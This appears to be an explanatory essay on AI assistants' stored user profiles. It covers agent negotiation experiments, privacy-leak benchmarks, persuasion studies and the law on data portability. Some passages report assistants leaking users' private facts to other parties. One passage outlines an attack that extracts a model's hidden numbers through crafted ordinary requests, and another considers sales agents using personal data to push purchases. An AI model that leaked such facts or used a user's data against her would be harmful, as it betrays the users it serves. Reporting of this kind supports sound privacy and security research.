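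In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models bargain over a single item and varied how much each side knew. In the simplest version, one agent named a price and the other could only accept or refuse. When the seller made the offer, it gained more with all ten models if it alone was told exactly how much the buyer valued the item than if both sides were told only that a deal was possible. When the buyer made the offer, the same information left the seller no better off with nine of the ten. Airlines usually set the fare, so Maya is in the first situation.

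Counteroffers sometimes helped the buyer. When both sides knew the exact values, a GPT-5.1 seller that went first took 97.3% of the gains if it could make only one offer, and 74.5% if the agents could exchange six messages. A Grok 4.7 seller still took 98.7% with six messages.

Erdogan and colleagues also found cases where exact information helped both sides. When two agents traded ten kinds of goods, nine of the ten models achieved higher total gains if each agent knew exactly how much the other valued each good, rather than just how the other ranked them. A trip that involves dates, seats, luggage and a hotel might be similar, because the sales agent can't suggest a good combination without knowing what Maya cares about.

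Withholding the $600 may not be enough, because the rest of a profile can reveal roughly how much someone would pay. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had agents shop for headphones on behalf of invented customers. Some agents received a description of the customer, such as a consultant who takes long flights, but no budget. Others received only a budget and strict orders to keep it secret. Another model then read each conversation with the seller and estimated the most the customer would pay.

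| What the shopping agent received | Average estimate for a $50 customer | Average estimate for a $500 customer | Rise in estimate per extra $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description | $88 | $510 | $1.00 |
| A secret budget | $111 | $222 | $0.21 |

Removing every mention of the customer's job, hobbies and finances from the conversations barely changed the result, and estimates still rose $0.93 per dollar. The remaining clues were in how the agent shopped. One agent, acting for a student, expressed concern about a $40 price difference, while another, acting for an audiophile, asked about driver impedance and didn't object to a $399.99 pair.

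Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role in the experiment, so it may have been unusually good at reading its own behaviour. The customers' "true" price limits were the researchers' own idea of what such customers would pay, so the test shows that the model could recover the intended type of customer, not a real person's limit. Estimates for individual customers were off by $48 on average, but a seller doesn't need much accuracy to sort buyers into a $400 group and a $600 group.

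### When it is proper to share something

Users have reasons besides money to withhold a preference. In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. Whether it fits depends on the kind of information, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. Maya can reasonably expect the airline's assistance desk to learn about her surgery if she needs help with her suitcase. But if the desk tells the agent that sets fares, it breaks the norms of the setting in which she shared that information.

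Sharing information can cost the user money even when it follows privacy norms. It is normal to tell an airline that she has to be in Lisbon on 12 February, so a privacy check based on norms would allow the message, but the message also reveals that she can't wait for a cheaper day.

Norms also describe what people in general expect, and individuals differ. In *CIDER*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 169 people about 60 invented situations in which somebody shares information against the usual norms, such as a coach telling a friend about an athlete's medical problem. Each situation had nine versions, which varied in how detailed the message was and how easily it identified the person. Participants accepted 73.8% of the messages that were general and anonymous, but only 29.2% of those that were very detailed and named the person. Leaving out details therefore makes sharing much more acceptable,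 but some details are necessary, such as a passenger's name when booking a flight.

Guo and colleagues then tested whether models could predict each person's answers. About half of the answers were "yes". GPT-5.4 was right 61.9% of the time with no information about the person and 72.5% after seeing that person's answers in six other situations. A user's past decisions about sharing would therefore be worth including in her profile, but an assistant that relied on them would still misjudge more than a quarter of cases. When models got all nine versions of a situation wrong, they were more often too cautious than too permissive. The situations were about friends, colleagues and relatives, so people may decide differently when companies are involved.

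### Leaks from agents with memory

An assistant may reveal private facts even when nobody is trying to extract them. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models the memories of ten invented people, with about 147 facts each, and asked the models to write messages to landlords, doctors, employers and others. For each message, some facts were necessary to share and others were inappropriate. GPT-5 labelled the facts from the viewpoints of people with strong, moderate and weak concern for privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels that were the same from all three viewpoints.

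| Model | Private facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The first column shows the worst case over about 46 tasks, with five attempts at each, so its rates are much higher than the chance of a leak in one message. For GPT-5, the rate was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% with five runs of each task. The models usually picked the right subject but shared too much about it. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed and leaked 14.3% of the ones it should have withheld. Stricter instructions reduced the leaks but also led the model to leave out more of the necessary facts.

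All these models are out of date, and the test has weaknesses. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that many of the test's memories make sense only alongside others, and that the public version lacks labels for much of the data.

Later tests are closer to Maya's situation because the assistant deals with another agent. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) turned the *CIMemories* tasks into conversations between two agents. Leaks rose as much as threefold when each conversation had six turns instead of one. The models were small and open, and those that shared more of what a task required also tended to leak more. Mireshghallah and colleagues found fewer leaks when models reasoned step by step, but Sharma and colleagues found slightly more.

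*AgentCIScope* (2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks and found that they protected passwords and identifying details far better than information about a person's circumstances and behaviour. In a negotiation, hiding Maya's passport number matters less than hiding that she has no other way to reach Lisbon. The study used tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had already leaked something, so its results don't show how often agents leak in ordinary use.

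A determined seller could learn more than these tests suggest. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on eight commercial models that infers a secret without asking for it. The attacker sends ordinary requests and looks for the secret's slight effects on the answers. This recovered two-digit numbers almost perfectly and exactly recovered four-digit numbers 82% of the time. So a secret budget may be safe from a seller that only reads the conversation, but not from one that can send the agent many specially chosen messages.

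### Persuasion with personal data

A sales agent could also use the profile to change what Maya wants. For example, it might mention her recovery when it offers her a business-class seat. Unlike the sycophantic assistants described earlier, which had nothing to gain by agreeing with a user, a sales agent earns more if she buys the more expensive ticket.

The best-known evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate an issue online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time. Without them, it was not significantly more persuasive than a human.

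Those results compare GPT-4 with people. Judging the risk to Maya requires comparing the same agent with and without her profile, and larger studies that made this kind of comparison found little difference. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) showed political messages to 8,587 people and found that messages GPT-4 tailored to the reader were, overall, no more persuasive than untailored ones. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested nearly 77,000 people. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in their opinions, while the way developers trained and prompted the model mattered far more.

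These studies were about political and social issues, and mostly used a few facts about each person. None tested whether months of stored memories help an agent sell a ticket. There is currently stronger evidence that a seller could use Maya's profile to set her price than to change her mind.

### Three ways to reveal less

Maya can limit what the airline learns in several ways, and each has a cost.

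| Protection | What the airline learns | What it may cost Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Send a rule without its reason | She won't fly before 9 a.m. | A higher fare on later flights |
| Answer yes or no to each offer | Which offers she accepts | Her exact limit, after enough answers |
| Have her own agent filter the offers | Her route, her date and what she buys | Any deal the airline doesn't list |

Leaving out the reason keeps her surgery private but doesn't protect her from a higher price. If the airline knows she won't take its $380 flight at 7 a.m., it can raise the $420 fare for its 10 a.m. flight without the risk that she will switch to the cheaper one.

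Yes-or-no answers reveal less at first. In the simple two-good trades that Erdogan and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Sol agents achieved 97.7% of possible gains when each knew only which good the other preferred, and 90.8% when they knew exact values. But a seller could work out Maya's price limit from enough honest yes-or-no answers, just as an agent could work out her 9 a.m. rule.

An assistant's honesty can weaken its user's bargaining position. A human buyer might turn down $500 as a bargaining move, so a seller learns little from her "no". If a company trains its assistant never to mislead anyone, sellers can rely on the assistant's answers. Such an assistant should decline all questions about price limits, and it should do so for every user, because a refusal to answer reveals something only if other buyers answer. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) includes a test of this kind, in which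 an agent selling a used car is told not to reveal its owner's $12,000 minimum and the buyer immediately asks for the lowest price it would take.

The third method reveals the least. Maya's agent asks for every flight to Lisbon on 12 February, then applies her 9 a.m. rule, seat preference and price limit itself. In the pricing example, the airline can't distinguish her from other buyers, so she pays $400 and keeps her $200. This works only if the agent makes the same plain request for everyone, since the headphone experiment showed how much an agent's questions can reveal. The airline must also have no other way to recognise her, such as a frequent-flyer number linked to her past purchases. Alavi and Nozari propose a similar defence, an intermediary that turns a personal description into a generic query, but they did not test it.

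A filter could miss a good deal that the airline would put together only if it knew Maya's preferences. A neutral mediator might find it. In one experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, a third agent received both sides' exact values and proposed a trade that either side could refuse. The two sides' combined gains then came close to the maximum. However, the mediator was instructed to maximise the total rather than either side's share, and Maya would have to trust whoever ran it.

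None of these methods helps if the $10 discount has already persuaded the other buyers to prove their limits. The airline then charges every silent buyer $600, and Maya's agent cannot find a cheaper fare. A second airline with the same costs would help her more. It could profitably offer her the trip for $590, and the first airline would have to charge even less to keep her.

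## Why providers export, import or withhold user records

A second assistant puts little pressure on Maya's current one compared with the pressure between airlines, because to switch assistants she would have to leave her record behind or move it imperfectly. She gives up nothing by flying with a second airline, so its competition can lower her fare.

Suppose the record saves her $10 worth of trouble a month, and a new assistant recovers a quarter of that benefit with each month of conversations. She loses $10 in the first month, then $7.50, $5 and $2.50, or $25 in total. Economists call this a switching cost. Her current provider can be up to $25 worse than its rival, in price or quality, before she has a reason to leave. If a transferred profile preserves a share ρ of the benefit from the first day, the cost falls to

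(1 − ρ) × $25

which is $10 when ρ is 0.6.

Switching agents may also be emotionally difficult. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes that leaving is harder when the record includes intimate disclosures, and that portability rights and shared standards would reduce the effect. *The Memory Wars* (2025) compares switching to a "cognitive amputation". These are a theoretical proposition and a metaphor, not evidence of how many people stay for this reason.

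*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) distinguishes the work of switching providers from the problem of information a company won't release. AI agents can increasingly do the switching work, such as matching one system's fields to another's and checking that the data arrived, so lock-in lasts only where the other side refuses to move or the useful context can't leave. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) similarly sees companies' lasting advantage shifting from the size of their networks to their understanding of individual users.

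Each provider therefore gains from easy imports and loses from easy exports, but the balance depends on its size. Suppose one company has 10 million users and another has 2 million, and easier transfers lead 5% of each company's users to switch to the other. The large company loses 500,000 users and gains 100,000, so the small one has a net gain of 400,000. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) cites research linking lower switching costs to more turnover and stronger competition, although some economists doubt that this always holds. Even a large company has a commercial reason to allow exports, because new customers may avoid a product they can't leave.

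### What the companies offer

The main assistants' tools partly fit this account.

| Assistant | Bringing a record in | Taking a record out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Pasted memories and whole chat archives | Chats, as separate pairs of prompt and response |
| Claude | Pasted memories | Memories and chats |
| ChatGPT | Text pasted into an ordinary chat | Chats; users copy their memories separately |

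According to Attention Markets' *Liquifying Your AI Conversations*, Google lets Gemini users import complete archives from rivals, but its own export breaks conversations into pairs, so a reader can't see how they developed. Google may want imports for advertising as well as subscriptions. MediaPost's *Google Lets Users 'Import Memories' Into Gemini* (2026) predicts that they will matter a great deal to advertisers.

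Dash and colleagues recovered some saved memories from ChatGPT's official export, in its log of calls to the bio tool, though few users would think to look there. MemoryPlugin, which sells a tool for moving memories, therefore oversimplifies when it states that the export leaves them out. Anthropic makes Claude's memories about as easy to export as to import, as one would expect from a company with fewer users to lose.

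Three companies are too few to test the theory properly, and incentives don't explain everything they do. For example, Google kept its memory import out of most of Europe in April 2026. It presumably wanted new users there as much as anywhere, so legal caution is a more likely reason.

The Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) describes progress so far as "inconsistent and very incomplete". It also notes that chat histories are easy to locate, but the data that adapts an agent to its user may be spread across the "harness", the software around the model that supplies memory, files, tools and permissions. This would make transfers difficult even if every company were willing to allow them. For example, if an assistant checks with its user before large purchases because of a permission setting, an export of the user's memories could omit that setting.

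### What European law covers

Article 20 of the GDPR lets people obtain personal data they have "provided" to a company in a machine-readable format, and have it sent directly to another company where that is technically feasible. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026), which translates the law into rules a computer can check, lists four conditions: the person must request the transfer, the data must be about that person, the processing must be automatic, and its legal basis must be consent or a contract. An exception applies if the transfer would harm other people's rights, which could matter for entries about Maya's colleagues.

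In the paper's example, a user named Sofia has a right to the data she gave a service called PulsePath and to the data it observed as she used it. She keeps that right even if PulsePath offers only PDFs, refuses a direct transfer or makes vague claims about "internal analytics".

Regulators generally read "provided" to include such observations, but not the company's conclusions from them. If Maya lives in the EU, the portability right would cover only part of her profile on this reading. The broader right of access in Article 15 lets her see the conclusions too, normally within a month, but doesn't require the company to supply them in a format that another assistant can use.

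| Maya's entry | What Article 20 lets her transfer | What she can obtain only under Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| No flights before 9 a.m. | Her message, including the surgery and the March date | Anything the assistant added to the rule |
| Keep answers short | Her instruction | Any wider meaning the assistant gave it |
| Prefers aisle seats | The two booking confirmations she pasted | The inferred preference |
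| Will pay up to $600 | The messages and purchases behind the guess | The $600 figure |

Article 20 thus gives a new assistant the evidence without the old one's interpretation. That may be an advantage if the new assistant draws its own conclusions well, and it keeps a doubtful $600 figure from spreading. But if Maya has deleted the confirmations, the old provider can keep the inference without having to export anything. A provider could also avoid Article 20 by relying on its "legitimate interests" to build the memory, because the article applies only to processing based on consent or a contract.

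Article 20 doesn't oblige the new company to accept the data. Direct transfers remain rare, although DTI doubts that technical difficulty is still a plausible excuse. Compliance with the right of access is also patchy. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (Pöhn and Gruschka, 2025) compared major online services' exports from 2018 and 2023 and found that none met every requirement.

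The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places a stronger duty on "gatekeepers", very large companies that run services such as search engines and app stores. According to the law firm Baker Botts, Article 6(9) requires free, continuous, real-time access to data that users provide or generate through their activity. It also excludes derived and inferred data, so it still wouldn't cover either of Maya's guesses.

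The duty applies only to services the European Commission has designated, and ChatGPT was not among them in September 2026. The Commission had just designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that this designation brings risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers from January 2027. The designation doesn't give Maya a new right to move her memories.

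ChatGPT's search function makes a designation under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) more plausible, because the DMA covers online search engines but has no category for generative AI. OpenAI would still have to meet separate tests of size and market position. The DMA also covers virtual assistants, which it defines broadly enough that an agent that books flights might qualify. The Open Markets Institute and others have asked the Commission to designate assistants and chatbots. Any designation would leave open whether the data portability duty covered only ChatGPT's search function or also its chats and memories.

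### Whether Utah's law reaches chatbots

The *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025), in force since 1 July 2026, requires social media companies to let users share their data with other services through an open protocol. It does not cover ordinary AI assistants, because it defines social media as services that mainly display content from account holders, give them profiles that others can see, and connect them with one another. A user's conversations with an assistant are private, and the company's model writes half of them.

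Even if Utah extended the act to chatbots, companies wouldn't have to hand over "inferences, analyses, or derived data". Maya could move her two statements but not the two guesses, much as in Europe. The Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026), which take effect in July 2027, add a deadline of five business days for supplying a copy and let users choose to transfer only part of their data. Under the amendments, no company has to accept data from another.

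A newer bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have required companies that run companion chatbots to follow the state's general consumer privacy act. BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) lists the bill as dead on 6 March 2026. It probably wouldn't have applied to Maya's assistant, because it covered chatbots marketed mainly for companionship. The general privacy act may already apply to large AI companies, but its right to a portable copy is again limited to data the consumer provided.

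### Arguments for portability

The Data Transfer Initiative would go further than these laws. Its *Digging in on personal AI portability* (2024) repeated the principle that portability should not extend to inferred data used to improve a service. Its newer principles, in *The path forward for AI personal data portability*, still exclude training data and model weights but include personal data that a service uses to customise its actions. Under these principles, both guesses about Maya should move, because one affects which seat the assistant books and the other which fares it shows.

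Two more of the principles address the risks of transfer. Companies should exchange data reciprocally, so that none can collect rivals' records while withholding its own. They should also check each other's security and privacy practices before a direct transfer. DTI has an interest in this approach because its affiliates include start-ups that build tools for moving personal context, and because it runs a registry that vets recipients of transferred data. DTI takes no position on legislation.

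CDT, the digital rights group behind Selective Memory, wants companies to improve portability now. It doesn't sell memory software. The Data Transfer Initiative cites Kevin Bankston's June 2026 post for CDT, "Don't Let Perfect be the Enemy of Portable", for the point that companies could do more, especially on imports. CDT's filtering tool partly answers the privacy objection, but it leaves much of the work to the user, who has to decide what is sensitive, including what her chats reveal about other people.

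In *Data Portability Revisited*, Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025) argue that portability is too modest a goal. They say current law mostly serves the companies that hold the data, because individuals can only ask one company to send it to another. They propose that people gather their data in a secure space of their own, where AI applications could use it. Paulius Jurcys, one of the four, co-founded the personal-data company Prifina, and Fertik is a venture investor, so both might benefit from a market for such products.

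The article was published in a law journal in May 2025 but covers the law only up to September 2024, before Gemini and Claude had import tools. Those tools show that companies will sometimes let users transfer their records without a new legal right. They also support part of the criticism, because each company decides what its tool accepts. A personal store, such as one built on the Human Context Protocol, would give Maya more control, but only if providers agreed to use it, and they could keep whatever their assistants read.

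In *Better AI Data Rights*, Van Alstyne, Parker and colleagues propose an "in-situ" right that would bring algorithms to the data instead of exporting the data. A rival could run its program on Maya's record where it is already stored, without taking a full copy, but her new assistant would then depend on the company she was trying to leave.

### Zep's objection

Zep, which sells memory systems to companies that build agents, argues in *The Private Agent Memory Fallacy* that portable memory "wallets" will fail. Its first reason is that AI companies have more to lose from sharing data than banks did. Banks could share transaction data with Plaid, a service that connects bank accounts to other apps, because they made their money from loans, deposits and fees. An AI company's main advantage is its knowledge of the user, so sharing that knowledge means giving up what keeps its customers.

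This claim is too strong because the companies do offer exports, although the limits on those exports suggest that the pressure is real. Article 20 of the GDPR already imposes a legal duty of portability in the EU, at least for data that users provide, contrary to Zep's other claim that AI companies face no such duty.

Zep's second argument is that people don't want the work of managing a wallet, which would require constant decisions about which agent may see which memory, for what purpose and for how long. Apple's tracking prompt succeeded, with 96% of American users opting out, because users had to answer only one simple question. By contrast, the number of Americans using Facebook on their phones rose 7% in the year to April 2018, despite the outrage over Cambridge Analytica's misuse of personal data.

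The Facebook figure is weak evidence about what people want, because users may have stayed for their friends, which is the kind of lock-in portability is meant to reduce. Zep's point about constant decisions is stronger, but it applies more to a permanent store than to a single move. Maya can change assistants with one export and a short review, then never think about permissions again. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) argues that export friction and computing costs are temporary engineering problems, while companies' reasons to withhold data will persist. This answers the practical complaint but accepts much of Zep's point about incentives.

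Zep also doubts that a memory can keep its meaning when it moves between agents. A goal to "feel healthy" might lead a shop to recommend organic food and a scheduling assistant to book a doctor's appointment. The $40 aisle seat presents the same problem, which a common file format won't solve. Finally, Zep asks who is liable if a poisoned memory passes from one company's agent to another's and causes harm. Nobody has a settled answer, but people already paste memories between assistants, so refusing to build better tools wouldn't remove the risk.

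Zep instead wants regulators to require automatic limits on how long companies keep memories, clear summaries, and simple ways to delete whole categories. These controls would help Maya while she stays with a provider but do little to help her switch. They would also suit Zep, because companies could keep using software like Zep's to build memory into their own products. A law could require both these controls and an export.

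### Who checks the quality of an export

A right to export a profile doesn't ensure that the profile will be good. By the time a user asks for one, the provider may already have lost them, and a careful summary would mostly help a competitor. The main exception is when the user might return or uses both assistants.

There is no good evidence that any provider deliberately makes its exports worse, but exports can be poor without sabotage. In Goyal and Ray's study, both models answered fewer than half the questions correctly even from notes they had written themselves. A provider whose own assistant can search old chats suffers little from poor notes, so it has little reason to improve the ones it gives to rivals.

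One remedy is to require companies to export exactly the text their own assistants use, so that removing useful details would also harm their own products. Claude's settings page already comes close, since it shows the memory text that Claude receives. The rule would also need to cover dates, sources and any chats the assistant can search, or a company could keep useful details there and leave them out of the export.

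A provider might still leave things out and cite privacy. Draft guidelines from the European Commission and the EU's board of data protection authorities (European Commission and EDPB, 2025) address a similar tactic in app stores. Under the draft, gatekeepers should not use other laws to weaken their compliance with the DMA, and should choose the option that least obstructs it. Under a comparable rule for memory, the provider would ask Maya whether to include her surgery instead of silently dropping the 9 a.m. limit. The final guidelines should appear by the end of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026). Moure and colleagues suggest penalties for vendors that lock in their users' context, including treating the forced use of a vendor's own memory service as illegal tying.

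Auditors could check assistants' exports with the method used in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025), which compared exports from Instagram, TikTok and YouTube with the researchers' own log of activity to see whether the data was complete and correct. The paper also checked whether exports were consistent across requests and locations. Consistency matters especially for an assistant that writes a new summary for each export.

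For memories, an auditor would also need to test whether the export is useful. The same assistant could make a set of choices three times: with its original memory, with only the exported profile, and with no memory. If it gets 18, 13 and 8 of them right, the export has lost half of the memory's benefit. The loss can't come from a rival misreading the export, because the same model makes all the choices. If real users donated their accounts for the test, a company would find it harder to recognise an auditor and prepare a better export.

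An audit also needs a penalty to deter degraded exports. Utah can fine a social media company up to $2,500 for each violation. Suppose a similar law covered assistants and counted each degraded export as a violation. If each one kept a user worth $60 in profit, the company would lose money only if regulators caught and imposed the maximum fine in more than 2.4% of cases.
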